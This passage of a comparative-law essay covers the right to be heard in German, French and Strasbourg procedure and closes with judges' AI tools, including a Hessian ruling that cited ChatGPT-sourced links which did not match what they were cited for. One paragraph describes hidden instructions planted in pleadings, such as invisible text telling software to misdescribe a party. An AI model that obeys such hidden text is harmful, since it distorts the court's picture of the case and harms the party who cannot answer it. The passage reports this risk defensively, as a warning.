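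The BGH's *Berufungszurückweisung ohne Entscheidung über Fristverlängerungsantrag mit falschem Aktenzeichen* (2024) lists several ways a court can violate the right to be heard by not giving a party proper time to reply. The court may decide without waiting as long as a reply would normally take, or before a deadline it set has expired. It may also set a deadline too short for an informed answer on the facts and the law, or ignore a request for more time.

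The last of these happened to a car seller in Braunschweig. On 7 September 2022 the appeal court announced that it intended to dismiss his appeal, and gave him until 7 October to comment. On 6 October his lawyers asked for two more weeks because the lawyer handling the case had been abroad and had not yet discussed it with the client. They used the file number of the division that had previously dealt with the appeal, so the request did not reach the right office in time. On 17 October the court dismissed the appeal, noting that the seller had not commented. His comments arrived on 21 October, the last day of the extension he had asked for.

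The BGH quashed the dismissal. The seller's request for an extension had reached the appeal court before the deadline, and the names and dates in it made clear which case it concerned. Delays inside the court could not count against the seller, even if his lawyers were at fault for the wrong case number. The appeal court did not have to grant the extension, but it had to rule on the request before deciding the appeal.

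### When the judge sees the point after the hearing

After the hearing, the parties can normally add nothing more. According to French Business Law's *Article 445 of the French Code of civil procedure*, parties in French civil cases may file notes after the debates close only to answer the public prosecutor or at the presiding judge's request under Articles 442 and 444. Article 442 lets the judges ask for any explanation of law or fact they consider necessary, or for clarification of anything obscure. Under Article 444, also translated by French Business Law, the presiding judge may reopen the debates, and must do so if the parties have not been able to debate the clarifications the court requested. If the composition of the court changes, the debates must start again.

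A French judge can therefore either invite written comments within a set time or reopen the debates. In May 2024 the Cour de cassation quashed a judgment of the Paris appeal court because that court had done neither. A temporary administrator wanted to sell parts of a building that belonged to a property company, and one of her opponents disputed her right to act for the company. In June 2022, after the hearing, the appeal court sent an electronic message asking for the order that had extended her appointment. It then relied on this order to reject the objection. The opponent might have had comments on the order, since another judge had issued it on application, without a debate between the parties.

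Written comments are quicker than reopening the hearing and should be enough for a point of law that needs no new facts. When the parties are likely to need evidence, as in the investor's case, reopening the hearing is safer. The judge should then state expressly that the parties may file new documents, because the written stage will normally have closed too.

Germany has a similar bar. Under section 296a of its code, reproduced in Lexmea's *§ 296a ZPO*, parties cannot put forward new claims, defences or evidence once the hearing has closed. The section leaves three other provisions unaffected:

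- Section 139(5) applies when a party cannot respond immediately to a notice from the court. On that party's request, the court should set a period for a written reply.
- Section 283 applies when a party cannot answer its *opponent's* submission at the hearing because it did not receive it in good time. The court may allow a later reply if the party asks. It must consider a reply that meets the deadline and may consider one that does not.
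- Section 156 lets the court reopen the hearing at its discretion. It must reopen if it discovers a significant procedural error that it can still correct, in particular a failure to give a required notice or a violation of the right to be heard. It must also reopen if a party credibly presents facts that would justify reopening a final judgment, or if a judge has left the court before the end of the deliberations.

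A German judge who finds a decisive new point while drafting the judgment will usually need to reopen the hearing under section 156, because the parties could not have asked for time to answer a notice the court had not yet given. If the parties consent, the court can also continue in writing.

French administrative procedure is stricter at this stage, because Article R. 611-7 requires notice before the hearing. A court that notices a ground after the hearing should therefore reopen the case, inform the parties and hold another hearing. In summer 2025, the Conseil d'État ruled that judges who close an investigation with immediate effect and then reopen it cannot close it immediately a second time without again informing the parties in advance. This prevents a court from reopening a case too briefly for anyone to make use of it.

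### Common failures and how to recognise them

**The notice is too vague.** A Greek pasta maker sold its products in Germany under the name Terra Greca. The owner of an older Terra Greca trade mark, registered for foods such as cooking oils and soups, warned one of the pasta maker's importers about infringement. The pasta maker sued to stop such warnings and won in the first court. The Frankfurt appeal court reversed the judgment because it considered pasta similar to oils and soups. It reasoned that shoppers knew companies such as Barilla, Knorr and Maggi sold both pasta and the ingredients for pasta dishes. The trade mark owner had argued only that all the goods were Mediterranean products.

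The court had said at the hearing that it disagreed with the first judgment about similarity. According to the pasta maker, it mentioned that Barilla sold ready meals as well as pasta, but did not mention soups or the brand Knorr. The record of the hearing did not show what the court had said, so the BGH, in *Unterlassungsklage eines Unionsmarkeninhabers gegen Abnehmerverwarnungen* (2023), assumed that the court had said nothing more and quashed the judgment. With a proper notice, the pasta maker would have replied that Barilla sold neither soups nor oils, that Knorr and Maggi sold no plain pasta, and that a few large groups did not prove a general practice. If a judgment relies on examples or inferences missing from the notice, that is a sign that the notice was inadequate.

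One party can be left without a chance to speak when the court notifies only the other side, or later, when the other side's reply contains something new. In the BGH's *Wiedereröffnung der mündlichen Verhandlung* (2011), a patient had developed pressure injuries after an operation of more than 14 hours and blamed the way the clinic had positioned him. A clinic employee testified that staff usually positioned patients correctly, but he could not remember this patient, and the clinic's papers contradicted each other about when he had been in the operating room. The appeal court pointed out the contradiction at the hearing and let the clinic reply in writing.

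The clinic then produced three more operation records and a printout of working hours. The court relied on these documents to reject the patient's claim without letting him respond to them. The BGH held that the court should have reopened the hearing or continued the proceedings in writing. In such a case, the judgment cites a document filed after the hearing, but the file contains no invitation to the opponent to respond to it.

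**The party cannot use the time given, or the court ignores the reply.** These two faults often occur together. In the BGH's *Gehörsverletzung durch mangelnde Gelegenheit einer Partei zur Stellungnahme auf gerichtlichen Hinweis* (2020), a pharmacy had mistakenly filled a man's asthma capsules with methadone, and he suffered severe brain damage. The first court awarded him 162,513.64 euros because he could no longer do his share of the housework. At the appeal hearing, the Stuttgart court told him that he needed to separate the hours his partner spent nursing him from those she spent on the household, and then closed the hearing. When he later sent further details, the court refused to consider them because they were late and he had not asked for extra time.

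The BGH quashed this part of the judgment. The man had won in the first court, so the appeal court should have told him before the hearing that it wanted more detail. Since he plainly could not work out the hours on the spot, the court should have adjourned even without a request. Because it did not, it had to read his late submission and consider whether to reopen the case. German law is more generous here than the European Court of Human Rights was in *Vegotex*, where the company's failure to ask for an adjournment counted against it. The German rule is preferable when the court has caused the lack of time, because a lawyer faced with a new point at a hearing may not realise immediately how much work it will involve.

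If a court gives judgment on the day of the notice, this suggests that the parties had no usable time to reply, unless they could answer fully at once. Giving judgment while a request for an extension is pending suggests the same. The court may have ignored a reply if it states that a party did not comment when the file contains that party's comments, or if its reasoning merely repeats the notice.

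### Whether giving notice shows bias

A notice often helps one party. If the judge had been about to reject the investor's claim because she could not prove that she would have refused the bond, a notice about loss of chance could have saved 20,000 euros of it. The adviser might well feel that the judge had taken the investor's side.

German courts generally reject bias challenges based on a judge's notice to a party. In a case before the BGH (2025), a lawyer who had lost his licence wanted to appeal. The presiding judge told him that the deadline for giving reasons had expired and could not be extended, that the appeal therefore seemed inadmissible and that he might withdraw it. The lawyer accused him of bias. The BGH held that giving such information is part of a judge's work and does not by itself justify a challenge. It considered the challenge so clearly unsuitable that the presiding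 judge could take part in rejecting it. The OLG München's *Unbegründete Richterablehnung in Dieselfall wegen Hinweises auf offensichtlich fehlende Erfolgsaussicht der Berufung* (2025) confirms that a notice the judge is required to give does not indicate bias even when it reduces one party's chances.

Another diesel case, the OLG München's *Rechtsgespräch kein Befangenheitsgrund* (2024), dealt with the objection that a judge who gives a provisional view has already made up his mind. The claimant had challenged the presiding judge partly because he gave a preliminary assessment while encouraging the parties to settle. The court replied that judges must disclose how they currently see the case to hold a useful discussion, and that reasonable parties welcome the chance to address the decisive points. Everything the judges say before their final deliberation is provisional, even if they do not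 expressly say so. A challenge could succeed if the judge's remarks showed that he would not listen to further argument or deliberate on it, or if other facts indicated an arbitrary attitude to one party.

This rule concerns what a reasonable party may fear, and it does not prove that judges easily abandon a view once they have written it down. But a judge who does not mention the 40 per cent has formed the same view, and the parties have no chance to correct it. It is worth adding a sentence that expressly says the court has not decided, although the Munich court did not require one.

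The objection is stronger when the judge cannot rely on a point unless a party raises it, as with an ordinary limitation period in France. A letter asking the adviser whether he has considered limitation would give him a defence that the judge had no power to raise, rather than warn the parties about a possible decision.

### How the replies can change the award

Suppose the hearing in the investor's case took place on 3 March and the judge noticed the point on 9 March. The judge could realistically reopen the debates and send the notice on 11 March, receive observations and evidence by 1 April and answers by 15 April, hold a short hearing on 28 April, and give judgment on 19 May. If the judge had planned to give judgment on 31 March, the delay would be seven weeks.

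By 1 April the investor produces an email she sent the adviser shortly before the purchase, saying that she would need the money for a flat within two years. This makes it more likely that she would have heeded a warning. Judges do not normally calculate such changes, but a simple calculation illustrates their effect. A 40 per cent chance means odds of 2 to 3 that she would have refused the bond. If an investor who would have refused it is three times as likely to write such an email as one who would have bought it anyway, the odds become 6 to 3. The chance rises to two thirds and the award to 33,333 euros.

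The adviser replies with a recording of a later call in which the investor asked for a higher return and said she could accept some risk. If an investor who would have refused the bond is half as likely to say this as one who would have bought it, the odds that she would have refused fall to 3 to 3, or 50 per cent. He also shows that she would otherwise have put the money into a fund that lost 5,000 euros over the same period, so a warning could have saved her only 45,000 euros.

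| Evidence considered | Chance of refusing the bond | Avoidable loss | Award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier investments only | 40% | €50,000 | €20,000 |
| With the investor's email | 66.7% | €50,000 | €33,333 |
| With the recorded call | 50% | €50,000 | €25,000 |
| With the alternative fund | 50% | €45,000 | €22,500 |

When a party responds to a notice with a new and decisive argument or piece of evidence, the BGH's *Gewährung rechtlichen Gehörs* (2023) requires German courts to pass it on to the opponent and consider the answer. If the judge stopped after the investor's reply, the investor would receive 10,833 euros more than if the adviser could answer it.

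The parties can also still argue their original positions. If the evidence showed that the investor would certainly have refused the bond, she would be entitled to the whole avoidable loss, but she would get nothing if it showed that she would certainly have bought it. If the judge began to think that she was partly to blame for not reading the prospectus, the parties would need a further notice, because that is a different ground.

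The court should explain in its judgment why it chose 50 per cent, including how much weight it gave to the email and the call. It need not discuss every remark in the replies. But if it awarded 20,000 euros and mentioned only the five earlier investments, the parties would have good reason to doubt that the judge had read their replies.

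## How a breach is found, and whether it must have changed the result

A reviewing court compares the judgment with the case file to find out whether the judge relied on an undisclosed point. If so, French courts usually quash the judgment without asking whether a hearing would have changed it. German courts ask whether a hearing might have changed it, and the European Court of Human Rights mostly declines to speculate about this.

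### Comparing the judgment with the file

The reviewer begins with the reasons on which the result depends. Suppose a court rejects a claim both because it was late and because no contract existed. If the parties fully argued the contract issue and the court decided it correctly, the result stands even if nobody had mentioned the deadline.

For each decisive reason, the reviewer looks for the rule and the supporting facts in the pleadings, the record of the hearing and any notice from the court. If a reason appears in none of them, the judge introduced it. If the court gave notice, the reviewer must also check that the notice named this point and not a related one, and that the judgment deals with the parties' replies.

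Case files often don't record what the judge said, so it matters who has to prove that the parties discussed a point. If the court had to give notice, a missing record usually counts against the judgment. The Cour de cassation looks for some trace that the judge invited the parties to comment, and in Germany only the file can prove that a civil court gave notice. This is fair, because a court can record a notice in one line, while a party would have to prove that something was never said. The main exception is the French presumption that parties who attended an oral hearing debated every ground there.

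A breach is harder to prove when a party complains that the court ignored its arguments. In its March 2026 decision on diesel emissions, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (BVerfG) repeated that it finds such a breach only if particular circumstances clearly show that the judges overlooked or failed to consider a submission. Judges may limit their reasons to what is essential. But if they say nothing about an argument that was central to a party's case and clearly decisive, the reviewing court may infer that they did not properly consider it.

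### Quashing in France

If the first court commits the breach and an appeal is available, the losing party can appeal and argue the point there. If the appeal court commits it, the party has two months from formal notification of the judgment to go to the Cour de cassation. That court quashes the part of the judgment affected by the breach and normally sends the case to another appeal court, or to different judges of the same one. Under Article 627 of the Code of Civil Procedure, it can instead end the case when nothing remains to be decided on the merits.

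French law considers harm in other procedural disputes. Under Article 114 of the code, a formal defect makes a procedural document void only if the complaining party proves that the defect caused them harm. The Cour de cassation does not require this proof when a judge has raised a ground without inviting comments. The woman who claimed a disability pension did not have to say how she would have answered the court's objection. The effect on the result matters only in that a party cannot have a judgment quashed because of a superfluous reason.

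### The German hearing complaint

Germany created a general remedy after a case in which no ordinary court could correct the breach. The First Senate of the Federal Constitutional Court thought that an appeal court had violated the parties' right to be heard. The BGH had rejected their further appeal as inadmissible because the appeal court had not allowed it and the sum in dispute was too small. The First Senate wanted to hold the lack of a remedy unconstitutional. The Second Senate disagreed, since the Court had long held that the constitution guarantees protection by judges but not against them, so the two senates had to decide together.

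*BVerfG 1 PBvU 1/02* (2003), the Bundesverfassungsgericht's plenary decision of 30 April 2003, abandoned the old doctrine for decisive violations of the right to be heard. A constitutional guarantee requires that a court have at least one opportunity to check whether judges have respected it. If the last court in a case commits the breach, no court has yet checked that breach, however many have already dealt with the merits. But one check is enough. If the reviewing court wrongly finds no breach, the party must accept the mistake, because otherwise each review would need another review.

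Courts had developed informal ways to correct such breaches, but the plenum considered them inadequate because people must be able to tell from the statute what remedies they have. The constitutional complaint was not enough either, because the Constitutional Court accepts such complaints only under narrow conditions and they do not stop the judgment from becoming final.

Not everyone thought a new remedy was necessary. The government of the state of Hesse warned that it would add considerably to the courts' work and lengthen proceedings. Some judges of the Federal Administrative Court asked why every decisive hearing breach should have a remedy when grave violations of other important rights did not. One answer, found in the plenum's reasoning, is that the state can expect people to accept a court's other errors largely because the court has first heard their arguments. Someone whose argument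 the court never heard has not received the one proper decision that the constitution guarantees.

The plenum gave parliament until 31 December 2004 to act and left it free to send complaints back to the court that had committed the breach. That court knows the case and can provide the missing hearing immediately. Huber (2005) quotes another lawyer's prediction that parliament would choose this solution because it was the cheapest. Parliament did so by widening section 321a of the Code of Civil Procedure and adding similar rules to the other procedural codes. The text is in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Rechtsausschusses* (2004), the report of parliament's legal affairs committee.

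A party must first use any appeal or other remedy that is still available. In 2023 the OLG Nürnberg rejected a hearing complaint as inadmissible, after the defendant objected that the claimant could still have challenged the refusal of leave to appeal to the BGH. If the BGH finds a decisive hearing breach when considering such a challenge, it can quash the judgment and send the case back without conducting a full appeal.

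If no other remedy exists, the party must complain in writing to the court that gave the decision, within two weeks of learning of the breach. The party must show that the date it gives for learning of the breach is credible, and cannot complain once a year has passed since the court announced the decision. The complaint must identify the decision and explain how the court violated the right to be heard and why the violation was decisive. In criminal cases, the 2004 text allowed only one week for a complaint against a decision on an appeal on points of law.

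The court lets the opponent comment where necessary. If the complaint succeeds, the case returns to the stage it had reached before the hearing closed, but only as far as the breach requires. The parties can then add facts and arguments, and the court confirms its judgment or replaces it. If the complaint fails, the court rejects it in a brief order that no one can appeal. The winner can enforce the judgment while the complaint is pending, unless the court suspends enforcement.

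The plenum allowed parliament to limit the remedy to breaches of what the constitution requires. If a civil judge breaches only the stricter duty in section 139(2) and no appeal is available, the party may therefore have no remedy.

Parties also cannot use the complaint to make judges reconsider their legal reasoning, as the court told a claimant in a 2026 administrative case published by Gesetze Bayern. This limit is necessary because almost every losing party believes that the court failed to understand its argument. But the same judges who heard the case decide whether they failed to hear a party or merely disagreed with it.

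### When a later ruling cures the breach

The decision of 4 March 2026 (2 BvR 1818/23) shows how a court can reject a hearing complaint without repairing the breach. A man had bought a used Mercedes diesel for 27,000 euros and sued the manufacturer for damages. The car reduced nitrogen oxides by injecting a urea solution into its exhaust system, in either a more effective or a less effective mode. The German motor transport authority told the Munich appeal court that, after a certain quantity of nitrogen oxides, the car switched to the less effective mode and could not return to the better one until the driver restarted the engine.

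The manufacturer disputed this twice in writing. It explained that the car could switch back while driving, and regularly would unless driven only briefly at low load. In August 2023 the Munich court nevertheless held that the car returned to the better mode only after a restart, and said the parties agreed on this. It inferred that the manufacturer had deliberately deceived buyers, and ordered the manufacturer to pay 2,064.28 euros in return for the car.

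The manufacturer filed a hearing complaint. On 23 October 2023 the Munich court deleted the words about the parties' agreement from its judgment and rejected the complaint, explaining that it had taken note of the manufacturer's account but agreed with the authority.

According to the BVerfG, a court can cure a hearing breach if it is able to take the neglected argument into account later. This works best for legal arguments, because the judges can explain why the argument fails, and resuming a case whose result was certain would then be an empty formality. But adding reasons to the decision cannot repair a breach such as ignoring a relevant request to take evidence.

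Because the dispute in Munich was about how a machine worked, the judges could not simply agree with the authority. They had to at least assess the manufacturer's detailed account and explain why it did not cast serious doubt on the authority's information and why they needed no further evidence. The Constitutional Court could not rule out that the manufacturer would have won if they had done so. It set the judgment aside and sent the case back more than two and a half years after the Munich court decided it.

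The manufacturer had made its argument in time and the court ignored it, whereas in a surprise decision the court relies on a point of its own without notice. The same distinction between law and fact should still apply. If the judge relied on an unexpected reading of a statute, the parties can object in the hearing complaint and the judge can answer them. If the point raises questions of fact, a party may need to find documents or witnesses, and the judge usually cannot cure the breach without resuming the case. Even on a pure point of law, a judge defending a published decision may be less open to objections than one who has not yet decided.

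### Constitutional complaints and their chances

If the hearing complaint fails, the party can still complain to the Federal Constitutional Court, normally within one month. The car manufacturer received the Munich court's order on 20 November 2023 and filed its constitutional complaint on 20 December. Many German states have their own constitutional courts, with similar rules about using other remedies first.

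A man in North Rhine-Westphalia lost his case because he had not filed a hearing complaint (Verfassungsgerichtshof Nordrhein-Westfalen, 2026). He had reported someone for stalking, and the prosecutors dropped the investigation because they considered the suspect not criminally responsible. He asked the appeal court in Hamm to order them to continue, or at least to apply to have the suspect committed to a psychiatric hospital. The court said that stalking carried a maximum sentence of less than five years and was not automatically serious enough for committal. It did not mention the man's argument that the stalking had lasted more than six months and therefore carried up to five years. It also referred to threats, although nothing in the case suggested any.

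The state constitutional court thought the Hamm judges might not have properly considered his argument, but it rejected his constitutional complaint as inadmissible because he had not first complained to the Hamm court about a hearing breach. He had to do so even though he had not expressly relied on the right to be heard, because a hearing breach was a plausible explanation for what had happened and a reasonable party would have raised it there first. This rule lets the ordinary courts correct their own mistakes, but people who do not recognise a hearing breach can lose their constitutional complaint because of it.

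Constitutional complaints rarely succeed. *Jahresbilanz 2025*, the annual figures of Bavaria's constitutional court (the Bayerischer Verfassungsgerichtshof), puts the long-term success rate of complaints there at about 2.31 per cent, roughly the same as for comparable proceedings at the federal court. In 2025 the Bavarian court disposed of 94 constitutional complaints, 13 of them by a decision, and one succeeded in part.

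Such complaints made up 96 per cent of the federal court's new proceedings in 2025, and of those it disposed of, nearly 90 per cent challenged other courts' decisions, according to the Corte Costituzionale's *Pubblicata la relazione annuale 2025 del Tribunale costituzionale federale* (2026), an Italian summary of the German annual report. These figures cover every kind of violation. Complaints about the right to be heard were the most numerous and most successful kind when the plenum ruled in 2003, so the success rate for hearing complaints may well be higher than 2 per cent. None of the figures measures how often hearing complaints succeed in the ordinary courts, where most breaches would have to be corrected.

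### What the Strasbourg court can give

The European Court of Human Rights can declare that the state breached Article 6 and award just satisfaction, which means money for loss, distress or legal costs, but it cannot quash a national judgment. An applicant must first use the national remedies and then apply within four months of the final decision.

*Nideröst-Huber v. Switzerland*, decided by the European Court of Human Rights in 1997, is the leading judgment on whether a breach must have affected the result. A family company had dismissed Armin Nideröst-Huber as chairman and managing director in 1985, and he sued for salary and a severance payment. After losing in two courts, he appealed to the Swiss Federal Court. The second court sent the Federal Court a page of observations defending its own judgment and asking for the appeal to be dismissed. Neither Nideröst-Huber nor the company received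 the observations, and he lost the appeal.

The Swiss government argued that the page contained nothing new and had not influenced the result. The Strasbourg court replied that the page's actual effect mattered little. Only the parties can decide whether a document calls for a response, even if the judges think it merely repeats the judgment under appeal. The Strasbourg court added that the Federal Court was unlikely to have ignored observations from judges who knew the file well.

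The Strasbourg court's reluctance to consider the result also limited the applicant's compensation. He claimed 8,500 Swiss francs, plus interest, for the costs the Federal Court had ordered him to pay the company. The Strasbourg court refused because it could not speculate about how a fair hearing would have ended. It considered the finding of a breach sufficient compensation for his distress and awarded him only his legal costs in Strasbourg, 10,775 francs.

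Reopening the national case is therefore often more valuable than just satisfaction. In the European Court of Human Rights judgment *Case of Janáček v. the Czech Republic* (2023), the applicant had to pay his former wife more than two million Czech crowns when their property was divided. He complained to the Czech Constitutional Court that the other courts had relied on one expert, whom a judge had contacted informally by email. The Constitutional Court obtained the judges' explanations, did not show them to him, and rejected his complaint. He asked the European Court for 20,000 euros for distress. It awarded him 1,389 euros in costs but no money for distress. It considered the finding of a violation sufficient, partly because he could ask the Constitutional Court to reopen his case.

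Not every applicant who wins in Strasbourg can have the domestic case reopened. Section 580 of the German Code of Civil Procedure allows a party to reopen a civil case if the judgment rests on a violation that the Strasbourg court has found. French law allows the re-examination of final civil judgments on this ground only in cases about personal status, such as parentage. If a French company loses money through a surprise decision and then wins in Strasbourg, the French judgment may still stand.

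### What a party must show about the result

Suppose the investor who lost 50,000 euros on a bond had received 20,000 euros for a lost chance, which the judge raised without giving notice. She therefore never produced the email that would have raised the award to 33,333 euros. In France she only has to show that the judge raised the lost chance without inviting comments. She need not mention the email until the case is heard again.

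In Germany her hearing complaint should describe the email and explain why it makes it more likely that she would have heeded a warning. The complainant in Brandenburg failed partly because he did not explain what he would have said. As in the diesel case, it is enough that the court cannot rule out a better result. She would not have to prove that the award would have risen, or even that a better result was probable.

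In Strasbourg, the investor could establish a violation without the email if even a diligent party could not have anticipated the judge's approach. But the Court would probably not award her the missing 13,333 euros, because it would have to speculate about how the email would have affected the national judge's decision.

The result can still matter under the Convention. In a few cases with very specific circumstances, including *Vokoun v. the Czech Republic* (2008), the Strasbourg court accepted a failure to show a party a document, because the legal conclusion had never been in doubt and comments could not have affected it. Since 2010 the court has also been able to reject an application if the applicant has suffered no significant disadvantage, unless respect for human rights requires it to examine the case. An early example, *Korolev v. Russia*, concerned 22.50 Russian roubles, less than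 one euro.

The European Court of Human Rights used the significant-disadvantage rule against several Czech applicants who had not received other courts' observations. The Constitutional Court had not relied on those observations, which merely referred to the earlier judgments. These rulings are hard to reconcile with the statement in *Nideröst-Huber* that only the parties can decide whether a document needs an answer. In *Janáček*, the Court narrowed the rule. A court that withholds observations must give very weighty reasons in its decision. It may withhold them only if they add strictly nothing to the earlier judgments and it clearly does not intend to use them. A judge who decides on an undisclosed point could never meet that last condition. In such cases, the significant-disadvantage rule should matter mainly when very little is at stake.

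The German requirement is reasonable for most litigants. A party who has something to say can say it in the complaint, and would have to say it anyway if the case resumed. The requirement also protects the opponent, who usually did nothing wrong, from another hearing that would serve no purpose. The requirement is harder on a party who needs a court order or an expert to find out what evidence exists. Two weeks is rarely enough for that, so courts should accept an explanation of what the party would have investigated.

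### Whether a hearing can be pointless

The argument for ignoring harmless breaches is that the answer is sometimes plain. If a statute allows one month to appeal and a litigant took three, it can be hard to imagine what the litigant could say. The English judge Robert Megarry considered this argument in *John v Rees* (1970), where the Labour Party's national executive had suspended local members in Pembrokeshire without hearing them. He replied that the law was full of "open and shut cases which, somehow, were not", and also mentioned the resentment of people who have had no chance to influence a decision against them.

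Megarry's reply shows that judges can be wrong about which cases are clear, but not how often, since lawyers remember the seemingly hopeless cases that succeeded better than the many that failed. Some decisions already described support him, though. The Paris court that counted ten days from a withdrawn notice thought the deadline was clear, and it was wrong. In *Stattgebender Kammerbeschluss* (2015), the German Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht) held that judges may not refuse to let a party question an expert merely because they find the report convincing. Questioning the expert is how a party would try to change the judges' minds.

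Judges who decide afterwards whether a hearing would have mattered may also be influenced by knowing the result. Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2001), in *Inside the Judicial Mind*, gave 167 American federal magistrate judges a short description of a case and one of several endings to the appeal. They then asked which ending had been most likely beforehand, and the judges tended to choose the one they had been given. A judge who reviews a hearing complaint also knows the result, and has usually written the reasons for it.

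English law has nevertheless moved towards considering the result. In *Malloch v Aberdeen Corporation* (1971), Lord Wilberforce said that a breach of procedure gives no remedy unless something of substance has been lost. Since 2015, courts reviewing public authorities' decisions must normally refuse a remedy if it is highly likely that the outcome would not have been substantially different. The German test is safer because any real doubt counts in favour of the person who was not heard. It still lets a court uphold a judgment when, for example, a party can suggest no answer to a missed deadline.

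### Experiments on hearing both sides

Psychologists have studied both of Megarry's claims, that a hearing can change a settled view and that people resent not being heard. Thibaut, Walker and Lind (1972), in *Adversary Presentation and Bias in Legal Decisionmaking*, asked students to judge a man who had injured another in a fight and claimed self-defence. Some students first received a series of similar cases that led them to expect unlawful violence. All the students then received the same facts about the fight. For half of them, one person presented all the evidence; for the rest, two people each presented one side. The expectation influenced the verdicts less when two opposing advocates presented the evidence.

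This supports the idea that an opponent can counteract a judge's first impression. But the experiment changed who presented the evidence, not how much of it the students received. In a surprise decision, the judge may never receive the argument the party would have made, so a hearing could have a larger effect than the change of presenter did in the experiment. The effect could also be smaller, because the students had only an expectation about cases of this type, while a judge who raises a new point has worked out a reason for it.

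The comparison with European courts is also imperfect. Mirjan Damaška, a scholar of comparative procedure, objected in 1975 that the single presenter bore little resemblance to a continental trial, where judges question witnesses themselves and the parties' lawyers add their own arguments. Advocates can also distort the evidence. In an experiment by Vidmar and Laird (1983), people who had watched a fight gave accounts that favoured whichever side had called them as witnesses. One party's reply to a new point may be slanted too, which is a reason to let both parties respond.

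Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990) tested the other claim in *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice*. They set 179 undergraduates a work goal. Some could give their opinion before the researchers fixed the goal, others could speak only after it was final, and a third group had no say. The students who spoke beforehand considered the procedure fairest. Those who spoke afterwards considered it less fair, but still fairer than those who had no say did. A feeling of control over the decision explained only part of the difference.

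A hearing complaint puts a party in a similar position to the second group, except that the court can still change its decision. The results suggest that the complaint is worth having but does not fully replace a hearing before judgment. However, the students also valued a chance to speak that could not change anything, so a litigant's satisfaction is poor evidence that a court has listened. The Munich court gave the car manufacturer a similar chance when it took note of the technical account but did not engage with it.

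Later research has confirmed that procedure affects how people react to decisions. *Justice at the Millennium* (Colquitt and colleagues, 2001) combined 183 studies and found that people who considered a procedure fair were generally also more satisfied with the outcome and trusted the decision-makers more. Most of this research concerns workplaces, where people have a continuing relationship with the decision-maker, whereas a litigant may never see the judge again.

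The experiments cannot show how much giving the parties notice improves the decisions of professional judges. Judges are trained, must give written reasons and know that a higher court may read those reasons, and these factors might weaken a first impression before anyone argues against it. The 1972 study also measured whether verdicts moved away from an induced expectation, not whether they were correct. A direct test would give judges the same file containing an unpleaded point, let half of them read the parties' comments before deciding, and have other judges assess the decisions.

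## When the new material comes from a judge's AI tool

A judge who takes a new point from an AI tool has the same duty to put it to the parties as a judge who finds it in a textbook. Article 16 of the French code and Article 103(1) of the German Basic Law contain no exception based on where the judge found the point. Cases are difficult when a tool changes what the judge believes the parties argued, or influences the judge without leaving a trace in the judgment.

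Courts in several European countries already use generative AI. The CEPEJ, the Council of Europe's commission for the efficiency of justice, surveyed its network of national contacts in October 2025 and reported the results in its guidelines, *Lignes directrices sur l'utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative pour les tribunaux* (2025). Of the 33 respondents, 46 per cent confirmed that courts used generative AI. The uses they mentioned most often were summarising documents and helping with drafting. About three quarters of those who confirmed this named general products such as ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot.

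### What a tool can add or leave out

Suppose the investor who lost 50,000 euros on a bond complains that her adviser did not warn her of the risk, and that he told her a bank had guaranteed the bond. The judge uses an AI tool to summarise the pleadings, and the summary mentions only the first complaint. The summary adds nothing new to the case, so the judge has nothing to notify the parties about. But if the judge relies on it, nobody will consider the second complaint, and the right to be heard includes having one's arguments considered. Showing her the summary would help catch the omission, but so would reading her pleadings, which the judge has to do anyway. The CEPEJ guidelines require judges to verify that a summary is faithful to the original.

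A summary that changes an argument can be worse than one that omits it. If the tool describes the investor's claim as one for a lost chance, when she claimed her whole loss, the judge will think the parties have already debated loss of chance and will not invite the comments that the adversarial principle requires. A French reviewing court would discover the error by comparing the judgment with the pleadings, but only after the investor had lost part of her claim and paid for an appeal. Judges can also misreport the parties' positions without software, as the Munich court did in the diesel case.

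The tool might also propose a legal theory that neither side has mentioned, such as loss of chance. If the judge adopts the theory, it becomes a ground the judge raised, and the ordinary French or German rules on notice apply. The notice need not mention the tool, because the parties can contest a legal theory without knowing how the judge came across it. The parties have nothing to answer if the judge rejects the theory.

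A factual source is different. If the tool finds a report on the bond issuer's finances and the judge wants to rely on it, the parties need the report itself, as the Strasbourg court requires for evidence that judges collect. The tool's description is not enough, because it may be wrong. The judge should also save a copy of the report, because a web page can change between the search and the judgment.

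Inviting comments is a poor remedy for an invented citation. The parties would probably discover that the case did not exist, but they would be paying their lawyers to check the judge's work. The judge may not even have to hear them, because citing another precedent for a rule that both sides have fully argued does not normally raise a new ground. A fictitious precedent can thus reach the judgment without breaching the adversarial principle. The CEPEJ therefore recommends automatic checks of legal citations and a warning for any that cannot be confirmed in official databases.

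Parties can also exploit a court's tool. The CEPEJ warns that documents may contain hidden instructions meant to distort an AI-assisted analysis, for example as invisible text. The adviser's pleading might contain white letters on a white page instructing any software to describe the investor as an experienced speculator. She would receive the complete document but have no real chance to answer the part that influenced the judge. Exchanging pleadings normally lets each side respond to whatever the other tells the court, but not if software reads text that people cannot see.

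### ChatGPT links in a Hessian ruling

On 24 June 2026 the higher administrative court of the German state of Hesse asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether Ukrainians who had first fled to Georgia and moved to Germany only years later could stay in the EU under the rules on temporary protection (case 3 A 2624/25). The answer depended partly on their position under Georgian law. Five web addresses cited in the Hessian court's ruling ended with a tag showing that they came from ChatGPT, according to the law firm VISAGUARD's *Administrative Court of Hesse reveals use of AI in writing judgments* (2026).

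Two of the sources did not match what the court cited them for. The court cited a 2025 article for a Georgian government decree of 24 February 2026, which did not exist when the article appeared. Another link was supposed to lead to a 2015 decree but led to a 2025 amendment. The court maintained that its findings were correct and that other sources supported them. It also said that judicial independence allows judges to use AI, but that they must cross-check the results, and that it had done so.

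The dispute was about accuracy, and in VISAGUARD's account nobody complains that the court withheld the Georgian sources from the parties. Whether the parties saw them still matters, because section 108(2) of the VwGO protects their chance to comment on facts and evidence. Few German lawyers know the Georgian rules on residence, so they could not prepare for these sources as they would for a German statute. A claimant who had lived in Georgia might have known that the 2015 decree had been amended. If the court did not show the parties the links beforehand, it also missed a better check on the sources' accuracy than its own.

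The consequences are less serious because the ruling was a reference and did not decide the case. The parties can still dispute the account of Georgian law before the Hessian court gives judgment. If the sources had first appeared in a final judgment, a party would have needed an appeal or a hearing complaint to dispute them.

### Invented parties in Mississippi

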